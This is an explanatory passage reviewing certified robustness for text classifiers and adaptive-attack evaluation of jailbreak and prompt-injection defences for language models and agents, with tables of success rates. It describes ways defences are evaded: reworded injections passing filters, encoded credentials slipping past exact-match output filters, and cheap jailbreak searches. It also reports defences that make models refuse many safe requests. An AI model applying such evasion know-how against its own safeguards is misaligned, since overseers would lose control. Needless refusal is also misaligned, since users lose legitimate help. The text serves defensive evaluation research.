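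Le and colleagues designed SHIELD mainly to resist direct queries, so a transfer attack is a somewhat unfair test of it. But its results against direct attacks were mixed. With 100 queries on IMDB, SHIELD cut TextBugger's success rate from 13.6% to 4.5%. On AG News, TextFooler's rate rose slightly, from 18.8% to 19.8%, and HQA-Attack's rose from 33.0% to 41.6%. HQA-Attack uses only labels, so confusing scores would not affect it.

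### Proofs of robustness

The defences above may fail against a better attack. Certified robustness means having a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter a prediction, whatever method the attacker uses.

Interval bound propagation is one way to prove that word substitutions cannot change a classifier's prediction. The developer lists the allowed substitutes for each word and finds the range covered by the numbers that represent the word and its substitutes. The method then carries these ranges through the network. If an input lies between 0.2 and 0.5, for example, a unit that computes 2x + 1 must produce a result between 1.4 and 2. After the last layer, each label has a range of possible scores. If the lowest score for the correct label is higher than the highest score for any other, no combination of the listed substitutes can change the prediction.

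The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For any x between 0 and 1, x − x is 0, but subtracting the ranges separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* that these loose bounds make the method hard to use on large networks such as BERT.

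Voting avoids this problem because it needs only the classifier's outputs. *SAFER* (2020), which works with BERT, creates many copies of a text by swapping in random synonyms, then takes a vote on the label. But its proof of robustness covers only substitutions on the defender's list, and a real attacker may use others.

RanMASK (Zeng and colleagues) trains the classifier on texts with random words hidden. To classify a new text, it hides random words in many copies and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. The proof of robustness does not depend on a synonym list, because a hidden word cannot influence the classifier, whatever the attacker replaced it with.

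Take the 20-word review that ends "the two leads were superb throughout", and suppose each copy leaves only two words visible. There are C(20,2) = 190 possible pairs of visible words. If an attacker changes two words, C(18,2) = 153 pairs contain neither of them, so those copies are the same as before. The attack therefore affects at most

1 − 153/190 = 19.5%

of the copies. Even if all of these copies switched labels, a label with more than 69.5% of the original vote would keep over 50%. The required majority rises with the number of changed words:

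| Words changed | Copies affected | Original vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | over 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.5% | over 69.5% |
| 3 | 28.4% | over 78.4% |
| 5 | 44.7% | over 94.7% |
| 6 | 52.1% | no proof possible |

Longer texts have too many versions to classify every one. A 43-word news item with four visible words has 123,410, so Zeng and colleagues sampled 5,000 and calculated a lower limit for the true vote share with 95% confidence. If the classifier assigns a label to 72 of 100 sampled versions, that limit is only about 64%, too low for a two-word proof in the example above. With 3,600 of 5,000, the same share, the limit is about 71%, which is enough.

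Hiding more words lets the proof cover more changed words but gives the classifier less information. On AG News, hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy, and at least half of the texts had proofs covering one changed word. Hiding 90% extended the proofs to five changed words and lowered accuracy to 91.1%. On SST-2, hiding 80% gave proofs covering two changed words for at least half of the sentences, but accuracy fell to 81.4%. At 90%, accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing, because most copies no longer contain the words that show the sentiment. In the example, "superb" appears in only 10% of the copies when two of the 20 words are visible.

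These published figures rest on a weaker argument than the calculation above. Zeng and colleagues multiply the affected share by β, the fraction of affected copies that voted for the correct label before the attack. This is sensible, since the correct label cannot lose a vote from a copy that was already wrong. But β depends on which words the attacker changes, and Zeng and colleagues estimate it from the vote over all copies.

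Suppose the correct label has 65% of the vote in the two-word example. Using 0.65 for β gives 65 − 0.65 × 19.5 = 52.3%, which appears to prove robustness. But if the attacker picks words whose copies were all classified correctly, β is 1 and the vote can fall to 45.5%. The estimate therefore does not guarantee robustness against the worst choice of words. Setting β to 1 would guarantee it, apart from sampling error, but would certify fewer texts.

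Even a strict proof doesn't cover attacks that insert or delete words, or that replace more words than the limit allows. Five words are about 12% of an average AG News item, while TextFooler changed 22% of the words in its original test on BERT. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell to 19.8% under another attack, MAYA.

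The proof also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. It guarantees the same label after any replacement within the limit, including "superb" to "terrible". If the proof covers replacing up to two words, the classifier may have to give the wrong label when someone reverses the opinion in a short review.

Later work has used the same idea in other settings. *MaskPure* (2024) certifies at least half of the AG News texts against changes to up to two words. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

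### What makes a comparison fair

Testing a defence requires rerunning attacks on the defended classifier, because reusing texts from an attack on the original model tests only whether those texts transfer. Knowing the defence can help an attacker further, so the tests should include adaptive attacks, which are designed with that knowledge.

The attacks also need to run under the same limits on every model. Li and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.84 and allowed at most 50 synonyms per word. An attack could change up to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, and could use 50 queries for each word in the text. That is over 10,000 queries for an average IMDB review, so success under these limits is weak evidence about an attacker who can make only 100 queries.

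Three defences were more accurate under attack when they could use the attacker's synonym list than when they had a different one. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Two defences that train on regions around groups of synonyms gained 11 and 16 percentage points from the same change. A developer who tests with a shared list will overestimate protection against an attacker whose list is unknown.

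Voting can make a defence look much stronger against score-based attacks. These are the accuracies under TextFooler on AG News when the defence reports shares of the vote or averages the underlying scores:

| Defence | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

When the copies are very similar, nearly all of them vote the same way. Replacing one word may leave the vote at 100%, which gives TextFooler no signal about which substitutes help. This protects against TextFooler, but a label-only attack does not need that signal. Li and colleagues recommend averaged scores for research comparisons, even though voting may be useful in a deployed system.

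Tests of randomised defences should submit each text repeatedly, because an altered text that only sometimes gets the wrong label will probably succeed if an attacker keeps submitting it. Researchers should therefore report how often the altered text and the original each get the wrong label. If an attack averages scores over several queries to reduce noise, all of those queries should count towards its query budget.

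To measure how much a defence helps, researchers must also run the same attack on an undefended model. Ahmed and colleagues measured BAE's 54.2% success rate on Bangla classifiers that had received adversarial training. BAE succeeded 51.7% of the time against classifiers trained on all of their attack types, and 56.2% against those trained on paraphrases alone. They did not report matching results for undefended classifiers, so the total benefit of the training is unknown.

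The 2021 benchmark made comparisons more consistent, but it covered only two classification datasets. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark added paraphrase detection and commonsense questions, and used complete test sets instead of samples. They left out general language models because Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 were less accurate than smaller fine-tuned classifiers in preliminary tests. They tested defences with TextBugger from 2018 and TextFooler from 2019, but with none of the newer label-only attacks, because the software they used offered few methods from after 2020.

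## Testing language model defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a language model's defences by running a fixed list of published jailbreaks or prompt injections and counting how many succeed. This static evaluation is unrealistic because the defence's developer has usually seen the list and may have trained on it, whereas a real attacker can study the finished defence and write something new. Researchers can simulate such an attacker with adaptive attacks, which they design after studying the defence.

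### Why a fixed list overstates safety

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks by recognising their wording. AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that many of these tests use, comes with a standard hand-written injection template. A filter that has learned to spot this template will block it in every test case, so hundreds of blocked attacks may be evidence only that the filter recognises one template.

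Lists of jailbreak prompts also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that jailbreaks using fixed personas did worse than its baseline on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, probably because developers now train models to resist them. A low success rate on a list full of such prompts is weak evidence about newer attacks.

Even recent attacks may suit only the system they were written for. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) took jailbreaks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and tried each one once against a Llama model with the same defence. Only 7% worked, while new attacks written for the defended Llama model succeeded far more often.

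Image classifier researchers had already learned this. As Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo*, many image defences withstood fixed attacks but failed in 2018, when Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner adapted the attacks to them. Some of these defences had made the classifier's gradients useless to standard attacks without removing its mistakes. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others broke 13 more defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which shows that adaptive tests can also be too weak.

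Nasr and colleagues point out, however, that simple programs break image defences far more effectively than people can, while skilled people still often outperform programs against language models. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier.

### Where the defences act

Most defences for language models work in one of four ways:

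- Added instructions change the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Training on known attacks changes the model itself. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore injections, and Circuit Breakers trains them to resist jailbreaks.
- Filters check the input or output. PIGuard and PromptGuard are small BERT-type classifiers that look for injections, so they can make the same kinds of mistakes as other fine-tuned classifiers. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text.
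- Limits in the surrounding software restrict what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs. Progent checks each action against a set of permissions. CaMeL plans the actions before the agent reads untrusted text and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences that used added instructions, training or filters. They used gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, model-led search and a contest for human attackers, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign and reached 100% against Circuit Breakers.

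For spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, static tests gave success rates as low as 1%, while the adaptive search exceeded 95%. But the results varied with the underlying model. The table shows attack success rates on AgentDojo for two models, and the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini completed with each defence:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | User tasks completed, Gemini |
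|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini, even in the static test. The 1% figure is for spotlighting with the MetaSecAlign model, which had a static rate of only 5% without it. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static injection with no defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly on that test. Under adaptive attack, spotlighting seemed to help GPT-5 Mini, though results varied a lot between runs of the search.

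An attack can succeed without information about the defence, though having it can help. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it had full details of how MELON worked.

Nasr and colleagues show that the original tests of these defences were too weak, but their results do not show which defence a developer should choose. They generally kept the benchmark from each original paper, so some results describe jailbreaks and others prompt injections, often with different models and attack methods. Their attack on the filters also had access to the filters' confidence scores.

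### Limits outside the model

The study left out CaMeL and similar defences because attacks on them would fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent's plan does not depend on untrusted text. Ma and colleagues included defences of this kind in AutoDojo, which tests ten defences. Their attacker learns only whether an injection worked. A language model uses that result to write a new injection, and repeats this for six rounds.

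Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% with PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter, another filter. Against Progent, the attacks succeeded only 7.7% of the time. Rewording an injection to look like ordinary data can get it past a filter, but it does not give the agent permission to make a forbidden payment.

Defences are harder to design when the user's request is vague. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the request does not specify which actions are legitimate. On tasks like this, attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the whole task. Progent and DRIFT, another defence that restricts actions, kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of task. But on many open-ended tasks they only let the agent read information, which can also prevent it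 from doing what the user wanted.

These restrictions also reduce how many tasks the models complete. DRIFT lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent lowered completion rates by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* also tested Progent, using a small Qwen model. Progent cut the success rate of standard injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attack that does worse than standard injections is probably a poor attack, so this result is only weak evidence for Progent. Limiting an agent's actions also offers little protection against misleading answers, since an agent allowed to summarise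 a document can still summarise it falsely.

### An output filter with no recorded leaks

Ordinary software can also check a model's replies before the user sees them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks. The target was a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three secret credentials in its instructions. Another copy of Gemini wrote ten attacks per round, read the replies and refined the most successful ones.

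A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each credential added 0.30, and the chatbot's name or long phrases from its instructions added smaller amounts. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a reply scored at least 0.9:

| Defence | Rounds before a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's message | 84 |
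| Higher priority for the developer's instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |
| All defences combined | none in 500 |

Short tests would have been misleading, because in the first 25 rounds against the prompt with rules at both ends, only one of 250 attacks leaked anything, and that attack scored 0.05.

The output filter blocks any reply that contains text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues tested the filter alone in three runs and the combined defences in three more, with 5,000 attacks over 500 rounds in each run. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but the six runs add up to 30,000, so the reported total may be for each configuration.

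The result is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the scoring program both search for exact text, so the filter blocks nearly every leak that the program could count. If the model encoded a credential or spelled it out, the reply could pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools that the paper recommends.

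They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their experiments complicates this. When they removed the output filter from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no reply scored above 0.10. A credential repeated word for word scores 0.30, so no reply contained one. The remaining defences, which included input screening, therefore protected the credentials much better together than they had separately.

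### What no leaks in 15,000 attempts can prove

Even with perfect scoring, a result of zero leaks would not prove that the leak rate is zero. Suppose each attempt independently has the same chance p of causing a leak. The chance of seeing no leaks in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05). With 15,000 attempts, the bound is 3/15,000 = 0.02%, or one leak in 5,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 5,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one leak.

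However, the attempts in this experiment were not independent, because the attacking model based each round partly on earlier attacks and used a library of just over 40 strategies. If thousands of variations on these strategies provided no more information than 40 independent attempts, the bound would be about 7%. Treating each of the six runs as one attempt gives a bound of 39%, but this applies to the chance that a whole new run of 5,000 attacks would produce a leak.

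Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. The contest by Nasr and colleagues rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so people had a reason to keep resubmitting trimmed versions of a prompt that already worked.

Repeated attempts to attack a model can be far from independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injections against that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some targets were probably much harder to attack than others, so further attempts on them added little.

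The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. An attacker who switches to an untested method may succeed immediately, however many earlier attempts failed. Willison (2026) makes this point about another system, for which 6,000 failed attempts did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, the 95% bound would be about 2.3%, and it would apply only to similar attacks and scenarios.

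### When static and adaptive tests disagree

Static tests can mislead developers choosing between defences, as Bayoumi and colleagues found in November 2026. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts to elicit each behaviour and could read the replies.

One defence was a self-reminder, a note after the user's message telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Another was spotlighting. The layered defence combined both and had the model review its own reply before releasing it. The last column shows how often Llama refused 250 safe requests that resembled harmful ones:

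| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive | Safe requests refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Llama, spotlighting did slightly better than the self-reminder in the static test, but the difference was three behaviours out of 300 and could easily be due to chance. Under adaptive attack, spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder. A developer who relied on the static test could have chosen the weaker defence.

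However, the self-reminder also made Llama refuse many more safe requests. On Qwen, the adaptive test showed no clear difference between the two defences.

Most of the increase in successful attacks on Qwen came from having more attempts, not from reading the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues tested this on 100 behaviours with the layered defence. The static attack succeeded on 11 behaviours and the normal adaptive attack on 48. An attacker that knew only that its previous attempts had failed still succeeded on 41. Making refusals less informative would therefore probably not have helped much.

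### Whether the attackers are realistic

Real attackers have limited access to the models they target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies cap requests, monitor for abuse and suspend accounts. Someone who sends an injection to another person's email assistant may never see the reply. Developing the attack on another model first may not help, since the injections that Hofer and colleagues developed on small open models rarely worked on GPT-5.

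Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence is not secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day. This is a sensible standard for claims of security, but it does not show how much the defence would hinder an ordinary attacker.

Many of their attacks needed few queries. Against spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 14 of its 800 permitted queries, compared with 13 without spotlighting. The attackers in tests by Ma and colleagues and by Bayoumi and colleagues were much more limited, but they still got past defences that had done well in static tests.

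The objection is stronger when an attack relies on information outsiders would not have, such as a filter's confidence scores. But an attacker can often test injections on a public product from their own account, then send one that works to many other users. A defence that stops only casual attackers can still be worthwhile, as long as its developer does not claim it stops determined ones. Willison advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

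### What a sound evaluation reports

A report should first say whether the attacker could see the model's parameters, confidence scores or replies, and what they knew about the defence. It should also say which safeguards were active. For example, VentureBeat reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without additional safeguards and 2.09% with them.

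Which attack succeeds more often can depend on the query budget, the number of queries an attack may send to the victim model. He et al. count an attack as successful if any query within the budget works. On Llama 3.1 8B with five queries, TAP, which uses a model to guide its search, succeeded 60.5% of the time, while Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt, succeeded 43.5% of the time. With 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded 96.0% of the time and TAP 91.5%. Reporting the success rate at every budget avoids having to pick one. Calls to the attacker's own models need a separate count, because some attacks make fewer queries to the victim by relying more on those models.

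The number of attempts matters even when each attempt uses few queries. Researchers should report the success rate for a single attempt and for several, and repeat the whole test to measure how much the results vary. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attacks on Qwen, the total number of successes stayed the same, but about a quarter of the behaviours changed from success to failure or the reverse.

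Evaluations also need to report success rates alongside false refusals and the share of ordinary tasks completed. The 250 safe requests that Bayoumi and colleagues used to test for false refusals were meant to look suspicious, so the defences would probably refuse safe requests less often in everyday use.

The layered defence needed one extra short check of each reply. The study's eight full adaptive tests took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics processor, so adaptive testing is practical, at least for small open models.

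*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Trying random combinations of known techniques produced one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It produced none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the paper could give only a minimum cost for those two models.

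These costs depend on the search method. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations met the threshold, compared with 385 of 500 combinations that experts had helped to design. The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to the target model's responses, so the estimates do not show what a persistent attacker would have to spend.
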